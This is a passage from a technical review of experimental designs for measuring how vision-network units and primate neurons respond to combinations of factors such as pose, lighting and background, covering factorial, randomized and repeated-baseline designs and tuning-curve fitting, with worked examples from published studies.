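*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) is the work most similar to the 2015 study. They tested models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with text, and three generations of DINO, which learn from images alone. Their image sets are full factorials with more than two factors. One crosses 64 backgrounds, 68 animals, three sizes and three textures, for 39,168 images. Another has seven factors, including camera height and background colour. None of the three main sets varies the lighting.

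Like Aubry and Russell, they averaged a model's output over all images that share a factor level, then measured how much of the variance the sum of these averages explains. The sum explained a fraction of 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained models, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The remaining variance in the trained models, around half, comes from interactions between two or more factors.

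These figures are not comparable with the 65% that the two main effects explain in AlexNet's fc7. Uselis and colleagues first kept only the directions that a linear classifier uses to identify the factors, then rescaled the activity so that every direction had equal variance, because a few dominant directions can inflate the result. In one of their constructed examples, the output contains no information about the second factor, yet the sum explains 99.1% of the variance before rescaling and 56.4% after it. The number of factors also affects the comparison, because more factors allow more interactions. Uselis and colleagues' score pools all the factors and all the outputs, so it measures how nearly additive a model is and doesn't show what any unit responds to.

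They also found that models with higher additivity scores were better at recognizing factor levels in combinations that the classifiers had not seen in training. For two-level factors, they proved that if a representation is additive and different factors change it in perpendicular directions, a classifier trained on a one-factor sweep from a single baseline identifies every level in every combination.

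Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, varied pose, background, lighting and viewpoint in the same scenes. For each of 100 base scenes, they made ten variants per factor, changing one factor at a time. They averaged the variance within each set of ten variants over the base scenes and divided it by the variance from all sources, so their measure resembles a total share for the whole layer. Compared with an untrained network, training usually reduced the relative influence of background and lighting but increased that of pose and viewpoint. They simulated lighting changes by randomly altering brightness, contrast and colour, and viewpoint changes by cropping the picture, rather than by moving a lamp or camera in the scene. The design also cannot separate first-order effects from interactions. Lindsey and Issa used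 it to test whether different factors change a population's activity in separate directions, and found that models in which they do tend to predict brain activity better.

*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) reports first-order and total shares for parts of a convolutional network when several image alterations are applied at once, such as blurring an elliptical patch, sharpening and flipping. For some units, the blur's first-order share is hard to detect but its total share shows a clear effect, much as in the invented units above. However, blurring changes the picture rather than the scene. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also divides variance among factors, but in a network that generates images, where the factors are properties of the text prompt, such as the first shape mentioned.

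With these methods and a renderer, the missing experiment would take little compute. Combining 10 poses, 10 lamp positions, 10 backgrounds and 20 objects gives 20,000 images. Running them through a network once would be enough to calculate each factor's first-order and total share of every unit's response variance.

### Swapping the eyes and mouths of monkeys

Neurophysiologists have published such shares for single cells, but for parts of a face instead of pose and lighting. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) recorded from AM and AF, two regions near the front of the temporal lobe where many neurons respond more to faces than to other things. Based on earlier work, they expected cells there to respond to combinations of features.

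The researchers cut photographs of ten monkeys into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and added ten background scenes. They made four full factorial sets of 100 pictures each, crossing eyes with mouths, inner with outer faces, heads with bodies, and whole monkeys with scenes. Including the separate parts, and with every picture in three sizes, there were 1,350 images. They recorded each neuron's response to every image at least ten times, which took one to two weeks. Fine wires implanted in the brain stayed in contact with the same cells throughout.

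One neuron in AM responded mainly to the eyes of monkey 9, regardless of the mouth, head, body or scene shown with them. In the stimulus set that varied eyes and mouths factorially, the eyes explained 0.38 of its response variance, the mouth 0.02 and their interaction 0.02. (Elsewhere the text gives this interaction as 0.2%, or 0.002.) For a neuron in AF, the mouth explained 0.47 of the variance, and the eyes and the interaction explained 0.01 each. For another neuron, the outer face explained 0.34, the inner face 0.03 and their interaction 0.04.

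The first neuron's shares add up to only 0.42, and the rest is presumably variation between showings of the same picture. The eyes account for about 90% of the variance that the picture explains. Noise also inflates the interaction share. With ten showings of each of 100 pictures, a cell with no interaction would on average have an uncorrected interaction share about 9% as large as its noise share, or 0.05 here. An interaction share of 0.02 is therefore not evidence that the cell combines eyes and mouths.

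Across the population, 208 of 403 neurons were selective for faces, and interactions again explained very little of their variance, at every recording site and in all four sets. Waidmann and colleagues classed 135 of the 208 as selective for the eyes, the mouth or the outer face. Interactions explained little variance in those 135 partly by definition, because a cell counted as eyes-selective only if the eyes explained more than the interaction did. The result for all 208 does not depend on that criterion.

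For cells like these, a one-factor sweep would have been enough to find the preferred feature. Showing the ten pairs of eyes with any single mouth gives nearly the same ranking of the eyes as averaging over all ten mouths. For the AM neuron, the average response to each pair of eyes predicted the response to the whole monkey with those eyes (r² = 0.92).

In a follow-up, the researchers put the ten pairs of eyes into five complete pictures of other monkeys and recorded 36 cells at one AM site, this time without selecting cells for their responses to faces. They grouped 24 of the cells as tuned mainly to the eyes, three to the rest of the picture and nine to the interaction between the two. Some cells therefore do depend on a combination, at least in an unselected sample.

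Like the study by Aubry and Russell, the four sets cross factors only two at a time, so an interaction among eyes, mouth and outer face could have gone unnoticed. Crossing all five parts at a single size would take 100,000 pictures. Showing each picture ten times would take a million trials, or between one and a half and three years per neuron at the pace of this experiment.

The result also depends on how the face is divided into parts. The "eyes" part was the whole upper half of the inner face, including the brows and forehead. The experiment never separated the pupils from the brow, so a neuron that responded only to one monkey's pupils together with the same monkey's brow would count as responding to the eyes alone. Waidmann and colleagues accept that cells may be sensitive to arrangements within such a region.

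## Randomized, fractional and repeated-baseline designs

A full factorial design with nine factors at ten levels each would take a billion images, so an experimenter with that many factors has to leave out most combinations. The experimenter can choose a subset by a rule, draw scenes at random, or repeat the one-factor sweep from many baselines.

### Half of a factorial design

A fractional factorial design is a balanced subset of the combinations. David Finney introduced such designs in 1945. Suppose pose, light and background have two levels each, which makes eight combinations. Code a side view, light from the left and a dark background as +1, and their alternatives as −1. Then keep only the four scenes in which the three codes multiply to +1. Here are the responses of two invented units to those scenes:

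| Pose | Light | Background | Unit that responds to side views | Unit that responds to left light on dark or right light on bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Left | Dark | 8 | 8 |
| Side | Right | Bright | 8 | 8 |
| Front | Left | Bright | 0 | 0 |
| Front | Right | Dark | 0 | 0 |

The two units give identical responses across the subset, although one depends only on pose and the other ignores it. This happens even though every pair of levels from two different factors occurs exactly once. For both units, the average response is 8 higher for side views than for front views. In the unit that ignores pose, this difference is the interaction between light and background.

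Statisticians call two effects aliased when a design cannot tell them apart. In all four scenes, the code for pose equals the code for light times the code for background, so the experimenter can estimate only the sum of the two effects:

$$\text{estimated pose effect} = D_{\text{pose}} + I_{\text{light} \times \text{background}}$$

In the same way, the effect of light is aliased with the interaction of pose and background, and the effect of background with the interaction of pose and light. Separating these effects from the interactions requires rendering the other four scenes as well. In those scenes, the code for pose is the opposite of the product of the codes for light and background, so the same subtraction gives the pose effect minus the light-background interaction. Averaging the two results cancels the interaction and gives the pose effect.

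Aliasing is a serious problem for units that respond only when several conditions are met at once. For example, the unit that gives 8 for a side view lit from the left on a dark background, and 0 for the other seven combinations, has a main effect of pose of 2. The four scenes in the table include the one it responds to and give an estimate of 4. The other four scenes all give 0, so an experimenter who chose them might discard the unit as unresponsive.

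Aliasing can be less harmful with more factors. With five two-level factors, a design that uses 16 of the 32 combinations can alias each main effect only with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor one. With eight combinations, main effects are again aliased with two-factor interactions. These designs work well if the higher-order interactions are small, which is safer to assume in engineering than for vision units.

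For a network, using 16 fewer images is little reason to choose a fractional design. Fractional designs make more sense with 20 two-level factors, which have about a million combinations, or with living neurons, where every image takes recording time. Testing a factor at only two levels cannot reveal a peak between them. A unit that prefers light from the front may respond equally to light from the left and from the right, so a test of only those two directions would make it seem indifferent to light direction.

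### Averaging over random scenes

In a randomized design, the experimenter sorts the images after rendering them. Averaging the responses to images with the same light direction gives one point on the marginal tuning curve for light. Because the other factors were drawn independently, each light direction has the same mix of poses and backgrounds, apart from chance. Sorting by pose and light together gives a pairwise surface, which is a table of the average response to each combination. The experimenter can use it to calculate the interaction between pose and light. The same images can be used for every factor and every pair. Physiologists have also used this approach, for example with cartoon faces whose features vary at random.

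The price is that chance differences in the mixture blur each average. If a bin contains n images, the standard error of its average is typically:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 - S_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n}}$$

Sᵢ is the first-order share of the factor used for sorting. The variance that this factor doesn't explain appears as scatter within the bins. The chair unit gives 8 for a side view lit from the left and 0 otherwise, so its responses in the side-view bin are 8 or 0, depending on the light. These responses have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, so the average over 100 side views has a standard error of 0.4.

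With 10,000 images and ten levels per factor, each point on a marginal curve averages the responses to about 1,000 images. Each cell of a pairwise surface has about 100 images, and each three-way combination of levels has about ten. The standard errors therefore grow roughly threefold with each factor added to the combination.

Chance also inflates variance shares. Suppose a unit ignores both pose and light but responds to other factors. If pose and light each have ten levels and the test uses 1,000 random images, pose will seem to explain about 1% of the unit's variance, and the interaction between pose and light about 8%. The interaction's share is larger only because it has 81 free parameters that can fit chance variation, compared with nine for pose. With 10,000 images, these false shares fall to about 0.1% and 0.8%.

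For a continuous factor such as light direction, the experimenter must also choose a bin width. Wide bins hide narrow features, such as the thin wisps in the curve detectors' tuning maps, but narrow bins contain fewer images. Instead of binning, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, recommend drawing a smooth curve through the scatterplot of responses and using its variance to calculate the first-order share.

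### Spreading the scenes evenly

Scenes chosen purely at random form clusters and leave gaps. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000, reprinted from 1979) describes Latin hypercube sampling, which can reduce both. To choose N scenes, the experimenter divides the range of each factor into N equally likely slices, picks one value from each slice, and matches the values of different factors at random. With 5,000 images, the gap between neighboring light directions is at most two slices.

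McKay and colleagues tested the method on a reactor-safety simulation of a water-filled pipe losing pressure after a rupture. The simulation had four uncertain inputs, and they ran it 16 times per sample. Over 50 samples, the standard deviation of the estimated average pressure was about a quarter of what random sampling gave. They also proved that the method improves on random sampling if the output always rises or always falls with each input, which is not true of a tuning curve with a peak.

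A later result by Stein applies more widely. As Drew and Homem-de-Mello explain it, Latin hypercube sampling removes the main effects from the sampling error of an average when the sample is large, and leaves the error due to interactions:

$$\text{random: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{Latin hypercube: about } \frac{\big(1 - \sum_i S_i\big)\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

For a purely additive unit, almost no error remains. For the chair unit, whose interaction accounts for a third of the variance, the standard error of the overall average from 1,200 images falls from 0.10 to 0.06. For the unit that responds only when the light comes from the side the object faces, all the variance is interaction, so the error does not fall. Tuning curves improve less than the overall average, because the scenes within each bin still combine the other factors at random.

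Sobol sequences also spread the points evenly over combinations of factors. They are designed for low discrepancy, which means that the number of points in any box within the space of scenes should be roughly proportional to the box's volume. Lo Piano and colleagues note that the points become less evenly spread from the first columns of the sequence to the last, so it makes sense to assign the first columns to the factors likely to matter most. Owen warns that even coverage is hard to achieve with very many factors, and that for some constructions the number of points needed grows roughly as the square of the number of factors. With nine factors that is only about 81 points, which is practical for most rendered scenes.

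Spreading samples evenly does not help with every unit, though. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) cite evidence in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* that ordinary random sampling may give more accurate shares when interactions among many factors are important.

*MAPS* may report the largest randomized experiment with rendered objects so far. For each object in 100 classes, the researchers drew 5,000 scenes by Latin hypercube sampling over nine factors. A full factorial with only three levels per factor would have needed 19,683 images per object. They showed the images to 20 classifiers and recorded the decision margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin describes the network's output rather than a unit inside it, but the same images and analysis would work for units.

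The researchers then fitted equations to predict the margin from the scene factors. Camera distance had the largest average effect, and the camera's elevation and roll and the background's saturation all mattered more than the light's power, elevation and azimuth. Variance shares always depend on the range over which each factor varies, so this ranking does too. Camera distance varied eightfold, which greatly changes the object's apparent size, and a narrower range would probably have made distance look less important. The researchers also repeated the fits with fewer images to see how many they needed for stable results. This check can be done with any randomized design and requires no new renders.

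### Sweeps from many baselines

A randomized design does not give total shares directly, because hardly any two of its images differ in only one factor. A repeated-baseline design supplies such pairs. The experimenter draws a random scene, changes one factor at a time, returning to that scene after each change, and then repeats the process from another random scene. Campolongo, Saltelli and Cariboni, in *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011), call this a radial design and describe it as iterated one-factor-at-a-time testing. The ordinary sweep from one baseline is a radial design of size one. They recommend that modelers switch from a single baseline to several, which takes little extra work and still changes only one factor at each step.

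Repeating the sweep turns a local measurement into a global one. Divide the response into its main effects and interactions, and consider a sweep of factor a. The terms that do not involve a stay constant along the sweep, so they add nothing to its variance. Averaged over random baselines, what remains is the variance of every term that does involve a:

$$\mathrm{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}_a\, f(a, b)\big] = V_a + \sum_j V_{aj} + \cdots = T_a\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

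Here b stands for all the other factors, the V's are the variances of the terms, and T_a is the total share. For pose in the chair unit, this gives 8 out of a total variance of 12.

A complete sweep is not necessary to estimate this. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a formula that needs only one random change of the factor per baseline:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i) - f(x_i')\big]^2$$

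The scene xᵢ′ is the same as xᵢ except that the experimenter has drawn factor a again. In the chair unit, when the light comes from the left, drawing the pose again changes it half of the time. Each change gives a squared difference of 64, half of which is 32, and averaging this with the zeros from unchanged poses gives 16. When the light comes from the right, every difference is 0. The average over both lights is therefore 8, the correct value. If the experimenter forced the pose to change every time, the result would be twice as large. With L equally common levels, multiplying such a result by (L − 1)/L corrects it.

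A design with k factors and N baselines requires N(k + 1) images, or 6,000 for five factors and 1,000 baselines. With this many baselines, the standard error of pose's total share for the chair unit would be about four percentage points. Puy and colleagues compared this formula, usually named after Jansen, with seven others on randomly generated test functions. It was among the most accurate both for ranking the inputs and for estimating their total shares.

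The averaged variance alone cannot separate main effects from interactions. Pose has the same total share in the chair unit as in an additive unit, which has no interactions, where pose contributes a variance of 8 and light a variance of 4. The total shares of all the factors add up to 100% for the additive unit and 133% for the chair unit, and any sum above 100% means that some factors interact.

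To isolate the main effect of pose, the experimenter needs pairs of images that share a pose but differ randomly in everything else. The covariance between the responses in such pairs equals the variance of the pose term. For the chair unit, the average product of the two responses is 8 and the square of the overall average is 4, so the covariance is 4, which is the correct value. If each sweep covers every level, the experimenter needs no extra images, because averaging the sweeps level by level estimates the marginal curve.

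The signs of the changes carry information too. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, build on a method by Morris that uses the average change from each step and its spread across baselines. They add the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. For a step from front to side view, or from facing right to facing left, three two-factor units would give:

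| Unit | Average change | Average size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 for a side view | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Needs a side view and light from the left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Responds when the light comes from the side the object faces | 0 | 8 | 8 |

From the average change alone, pose would appear to have no effect on the unit in the last row. With more than two levels, the spread is harder to interpret, because equal steps also produce different changes when the response is curved. Complete sweeps avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter can check whether the curves from different baselines have the same shape.

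But even complete sweeps do not show which factors alter a response curve. If the lighting curve changes shape between two baselines that differ in pose, background and object, any of these could be the cause. The experimenter could then cross lighting with each of them in turn.

Any design of moderate size can miss the combination that a very selective unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to only one of 100,000 combinations of five factors. Complete sweeps from 1,000 random baselines take 46,000 images and have about a 37% chance of including that combination, which is about the same chance as 46,000 random images. An experimenter who wants to find such a unit's preferred scene would do better to search for it by following increases in the value before the rectifier.

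### Four thousand images, many networks

Lindsey and Issa used repeated baselines to compare many networks, most built on the ResNet-50 architecture. They used 100 base scenes, each with ten variants for each of four factors, for a total of 4,000 images. The networks included image classifiers, networks trained to recognize altered versions of the same picture, and networks trained on tasks such as colouring greyscale photographs.

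They varied pose by rotating the object up to 90° in either direction about all three axes, moving it and resizing it. To stand in for changes of viewpoint, they used crops that kept between 20% and 100% of the picture, and they chose new backgrounds at random.

Their measure of invariance compares the variance within these sets of variants with the variance over all the images:

$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}_{\text{factor}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\text{all}}}$$

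Both variances are sums over every unit in a layer, but the fraction falls short of a true total share. The pose variants kept the brightness and framing of their base picture, so the design would miss an interaction between pose and lighting even with 100 baselines. The sweeps can detect interactions with a factor only if the baselines vary in that factor.

Their other measure, factorization, asks whether two factors move the layer's activity in separate directions. Treat the activity of all the units as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Lindsey and Issa averaged out the factor of interest and found the directions that account for 90% of the remaining variance. Factorization is the fraction of the factor's own variance that lies outside those directions:

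$$\text{factorization} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}_{\text{factor, within the other factors' directions}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\text{factor}}}$$

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, so they also compared the patterns of covariance that the factors produce, which requires no threshold. This led to similar conclusions.

Neither measure describes single units. Here are three invented layers of two units each, in which pose and light contribute equal variance:

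| Unit 1 responds to | Unit 2 responds to | Invariance to pose | Factorization of pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Light | 50% | 100% |
| Pose plus light | Pose minus light | 50% | 100% |
| Pose plus light | Pose plus light | 50% | 0% |

The layer with one pose unit and one light unit gets the same scores as the layer in which both units mix the two factors equally. Lindsey and Issa make the same point about their results and suggest examining the tuning of single neurons to find out which arrangement the brain uses.

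In the final layers of trained networks, factorization was higher than in an untrained ResNet-50 for all four factors, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was typically lower. Training can therefore make pose influence the activity more while interfering less with the other factors, rather than simply making the network ignore everything except the object's identity.

Lindsey and Issa then compared the networks with 12 sets of brain recordings and behavioural data from macaques and humans. Networks with more factorization tended to match the data better, even when the analysis controlled for how well each network classified objects. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with better matches, but invariance to pose and viewpoint did not.

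They also tested whether factorization matters for decoding object identity from V4 and inferotemporal cortex recordings. They rotated the average responses to different objects into the directions in which responses to a single kind of object varied most, without changing the amount of variance in either. A classifier then identified the objects much less accurately, although invariance was unchanged.

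Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that their comparison between networks and brains is only a correlation, and no one has yet shown that training a network for factorization makes it more brain-like. In the published reviews, a referee also objected that the scores depend on a subjective choice of factors, and Lindsey and Issa agreed that this was a limitation. For example, combining rotation, position and size into one factor called pose makes it impossible to tell which of the three is affected by training.

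### Objects and backgrounds are samples

An experimenter can cover all light directions by moving a lamp around a circle in small steps, but cannot cover all chairs this way. Ten chair models are a sample from a much larger set, and an eleventh does not lie between two of the others in any useful sense. The same is true of photographic backgrounds. Hue and saturation are continuous, so an experimenter can step through plain coloured backgrounds, but the results may not apply to scenes such as streets and kitchens.

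A study that fully crosses pose and lighting on one object therefore still has only one baseline for the object. For one strawberry model, the *MAPS* researchers rendered 100 background hues at each of 100 camera angles, or 10,000 images, with everything else at default settings. The resulting confidence maps differ between networks and show in detail how hue and camera angle interact for this strawberry, but not for other objects, such as a pineapple.

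It usually pays to spread the images over many objects. Suppose the effect of moving the light from right to left has a standard deviation of 3 from object to object, and a further standard deviation of 6 from scene to scene for the same object. An experimenter has 1,000 images, enough to show 500 scenes under both lights. The standard error of the average effect is then:

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{\text{objects}} + \frac{6^2}{500}}$$

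| Objects | Scenes per object | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.3 |

Using 100 objects instead of one makes the estimate more than seven times as precise without requiring more images. Using 500 adds little further precision, and with one scene per object, the experimenter can no longer distinguish differences between objects from differences between scenes.

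In the final test of viewing direction, Ding used each object only once. Each scene contained two different scanned household objects, randomly rotated, on a textured floor and under realistic lighting. This is a good way to test whether a result holds for objects in general, and the earlier result of a single shared plane no longer held in this test.

In a repeated-baseline design, the simplest approach is to draw a new object and background with each baseline. The object then stays the same throughout each sweep, so comparisons within a sweep aren't affected by a change of object, and the average covers many objects. To measure how individual objects differ as well, the experimenter needs several baselines for each object.

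### The designs compared for five factors

The table assumes five factors with ten levels each, except where it gives two levels. The numbers of baselines and random images are examples, and an experimenter can increase them for more precision. If the object is a factor, its levels are a sample of possible objects in every design, including the full factorial.

| Design | Images | What it can estimate | What it cannot show |
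|---|---|---|---|
| Half fraction, two levels | 16 | Main effects and two-factor interactions, if interactions of three or more factors are negligible | Responses at other levels |
| Full factorial, two levels | 32 | All main effects and interactions for those levels | Responses at other levels |
| Sweeps from one baseline | 46 | Conditional tuning curves at that baseline | Interactions |
| Complete sweeps from 100 baselines | 4,600 | Total shares, marginal curves and how much the curves vary between baselines | Which factors interact, without further analysis or images |
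| One random change per factor from 1,000 baselines | 6,000 | Total shares and whether any factors interact | Complete conditional curves |
| Randomized | 10,000 | Marginal curves, first-order shares and pairwise surfaces | Total shares, unless the experimenter fits a model |
| Full factorial | 100,000 | Every curve, interaction and share for the levels tested | Responses between or beyond those levels |

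## Fitting tuning curves and surfaces

Every design produces a list of average responses, one for each level tested. With ten poses 36° apart, the strongest response may come from a pose up to 18° away from the unit's true peak. Fitting a smooth curve estimates the responses between the tested levels and summarizes the list in a few numbers.

### Preferred value, width and gain

Three formulas cover most curves for a single factor:

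$$\text{Gaussian: } R(x) = C + A\,e^{-(x-x_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{von Mises: } R(\theta) = C + A\,e^{\kappa[\cos(\theta-\theta_0)-1]}$$

$$\text{ramp: } R(x) = C + g\,x$$

In the Gaussian, x₀ is the preferred value, σ is the width, and the gain A is the height of the peak above the floor C. A computer searches for the values of these four parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the measured responses.

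The Gaussian suits factors that lie on a line, such as an object's position or the logarithm of its size. The von Mises function suits angles because it repeats after a full turn, so it treats 350° and 10° as 20° apart. A larger κ gives a sharper peak. For narrow peaks, a σ of 20° corresponds to a κ of about 8. For gratings, the angle inside the cosine is doubled to 2(θ − θ₀), as in the orientation index.

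A straight line suits a unit whose response keeps rising with a stimulus value such as lamp power. Such a unit has no preferred value within the tested range, and a Gaussian fitted to its responses may put the peak far outside that range. *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex* avoids this by limiting each cell's preferred stripe width and flicker rate to within a factor of two of the range tested. If the response rises and then levels off, a saturating curve is better than a straight line. Lima and colleagues fit a saturating curve to responses at different contrasts and report the contrast at which the response reaches half of its total rise.

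Authors also mean different things by "width". A Gaussian with a σ of 20° has a half width at half height of 24° and a full width at half height of 47°.

### Choosing a formula

A formula with more parameters nearly always fits the measured points better, so the experimenter should compare formulas on responses left out of the fit. In a network, they can fit the curve to alternate levels and predict the levels in between, or fit a marginal curve to some objects and predict the curve for others. Straight lines between neighbouring points are a useful baseline. If they predict the missing levels better than the formula does, the formula's preferred value and width are probably not worth reporting.

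A formula's close fit to the same points used to fit it is weak evidence for the formula. For example, Lima and colleagues fit their spatial-frequency curves with a seven-parameter formula, one Gaussian minus another, using eight responses per curve. They accept any fit that explains at least 10% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.10), which they describe as a loose criterion for descriptive summaries.

Studies use different cut-offs for fit quality. *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports widths only where the fit explains more than 60% of the variation. *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams* requires the typical error to be below 10% of the peak response. A strict cut-off makes the reported widths more trustworthy, but it removes units that the formula describes badly, including those with several peaks. The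 results should therefore include the share of units removed.

### A peak that moves

Suppose a unit's pose curve is a Gaussian with a σ of 20° under every light, but the preferred pose is −30° with light from the left, 0° with light from the front and 30° with light from the right (the numbers are invented):

| Light | Pose −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.5 | 100 | 32.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
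| Front | 1.1 | 32.5 | 100 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| Right | 0.0 | 1.1 | 32.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Average | 11.2 | 44.5 | 55.0 | 44.5 | 11.2 |

Under any one light, turning the object 30° from its best pose cuts the response by two thirds. The marginal curve falls by only a fifth over the same turn. Its variance is the variance of each curve plus the variance of the preferred poses:

$$\sqrt{20^2 + \frac{(-30)^2 + 0^2 + 30^2}{3}} = \sqrt{400 + 600} \approx 32°$$

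The unit therefore looks more tolerant of turning than it is under any one light. Fitting a Gaussian to the marginal curve exaggerates this tolerance slightly more, giving a σ of about 35°, because the top of the curve is flatter than a Gaussian.

To recover the 20°, the experimenter fits all three lights together and gives each its own preferred pose p and gain A, with a single shared width:

$$R(\text{pose}, \text{light}) = A_{\text{light}}\; e^{-(\text{pose}\,-\,p_{\text{light}})^2/2\sigma^2}$$

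This surface has seven parameters for 15 responses. It works because it lines up the three peaks before estimating their width. In the row for frontal light, the natural logarithm of the response drops by 1.125 over 30°, which gives a width of √(30²/(2 × 1.125)) = 20°.

With many light directions, a straight line can replace the separate preferred poses:

$$p(\text{light}) = p_0 + \xi \cdot \text{light}$$

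If the three lights were at −60°, 0° and 60°, the slope ξ would be 0.5. A slope of 0 means the preferred pose does not change as the light moves, and a slope of 1 means the unit is tuned to the angle between object and light.

A moving peak can also mislead an experimenter who finds the preferred level of one factor and then varies another factor at that level. The marginal curve peaks at a pose of 0°, where the responses under the three lights are 32.5, 100 and 32.5. The unit seems to prefer frontal light, but its response reaches 100 under every light, at a pose that depends on the light.

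### Moving peaks in visual cortex

Neurophysiologists fit these surfaces to test whether cells prefer a particular speed. The speed of a drifting grating is its temporal frequency (how many stripes pass a point each second) divided by its spatial frequency. If a cell prefers one speed, its response must therefore peak at a higher temporal frequency when the stripes are finer.

Suárez Casanova, Lasky-Nielson and colleagues (2025), in *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores*, showed ferrets gratings in all 448 combinations of 8 directions, 8 spatial frequencies and 7 temporal frequencies, five times each. At each cell's preferred direction, they fitted a surface whose preferred temporal frequency shifts along a line in logarithmic coordinates, and compared it with the same surface without a shift:

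$$F = \frac{\text{SSE}_{\text{no shift}} - \text{SSE}_{\text{shift}}}{\text{SSE}_{\text{shift}}} \cdot \frac{n - 7}{7 - 6}$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of responses, and 7 and 6 are the numbers of parameters. The surface with a shift fit significantly better for 60.5% of cells, but most of the shifts were small. The median slope among those cells was 0.207, so doubling the spatial frequency raises the preferred temporal frequency by about 15%, whereas it would double in a cell that kept the same preferred speed.

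This test treats the remaining error as noise, so for a network, held-out combinations of levels give a better comparison. The surface can easily be fitted to network units too. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* fits a tiltable Gaussian hill to the responses of units in an artificial motion network, using 36 gratings for each unit. A tilted Gaussian hill is algebraically the same as a Gaussian whose peak moves along a straight line.

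A cell's preferred orientation can also change with spatial frequency. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste, 2016) compared each cell's orientation curve at its preferred spatial frequency with its curves at a lower and a higher one. The preferred orientation differed by 22° on average at the lower frequency and by 18° at the higher. Measurement noise inflates these averages because they use absolute differences, so an error in either direction counts as a shift. But the average signed shift also changed steadily from low to high frequencies, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

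Even a simple filter's preferred orientation can change with spatial frequency. Ayzenshtat and colleagues simulated cells as Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade out within an oval. The preferred orientation was the same at every spatial frequency when the oval lined up with the stripes, but it changed with spatial frequency when they tilted the oval by 30°.

A surface that fits every tested combination may still be wrong for untested stimuli. *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity* compares two models of neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain. The models differ in whether a neuron's preferred temporal frequency changes with spatial frequency. Both fit the responses to gratings equally well, and only responses to plaids, made by laying one grating over another, distinguished them. The model with the changing preference did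 better on plaids for neurons that respond to the motion of the whole pattern.

### Three ways to measure orientation tuning

Three studies from 2026 measure orientation tuning in artificial networks, and each handles the other factors differently. One of them, *TAVAE* (Meszéna, Murray and colleagues, 2026), models mouse V1 with a variational autoencoder, a network that summarizes an image in a set of numbers, called latent units, from which it can rebuild the image. The network has 1,799 latent units and was trained on small patches of natural photographs.

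| | Lima and colleagues | *IRIS* | Meszéna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientations | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Phases | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| Spatial frequencies | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| How phases combine | Average, keeping signs | Root mean square | Average of absolute values |
| Spatial frequency in the orientation curve | Average of all 8 | The most selective one for each unit | The only one tested |

All three orientation curves are marginal over phase. Lima and colleagues' curves are also marginal over spatial frequency, while the others are conditional on one frequency.

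For units that can go negative, the method of combining responses across phases affects the measured tuning. Suppose a unit's response to its preferred orientation swings between 5 and −5 as the stripes move, and its response to the orientation at right angles is 0. Averaging with signs gives 0 for both, so the unit appears to ignore orientation. Lima and colleagues could therefore miss orientation tuning in units that are sensitive to phase. The root mean square gives 3.5 and 0, and the average absolute value gives about 3.2 and 0. However, squaring makes a unit that vertical stripes push strongly below zero look as though it prefers them. This can't happen with the sparse autoencoder features in *IRIS*, which are never negative.

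Averaging over all eight spatial frequencies widens the orientation curve if the preferred orientation changes with spatial frequency, just as averaging over lights widened the pose curve. Lima and colleagues then choose the best orientation on this average curve and read the spatial-frequency curve there, so such a change could distort that curve too. They sweep eight contrasts only at each unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency, averaging over phase, rather than crossing contrast with the other three factors. The contrast curve therefore cannot show whether the preferred orientation changes at low contrast.

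*IRIS* avoids averaging over spatial frequency by picking the frequency at which each unit is most selective for orientation, rather than the one at which it responds most. The selectivity index does not depend on the size of the response, so the unit may hardly respond at the chosen frequency. Taking the highest of five indices also inflates the result by chance. To allow for this, *IRIS* repeatedly shuffles the orientation labels of all five curves and takes the highest index each time. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of these shuffled values reach its actual index.

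A unit that responds to only one of the 36 orientations is as selective as possible, but it would fail the shuffle test because its index is 1 before and after any shuffle. Smooth peaks that cover several neighbouring orientations don't have this problem, because shuffling scatters them.

*IRIS* then fits a von Mises function to each selective unit and calculates how far from the peak the response falls to half:

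$$\text{half-width} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

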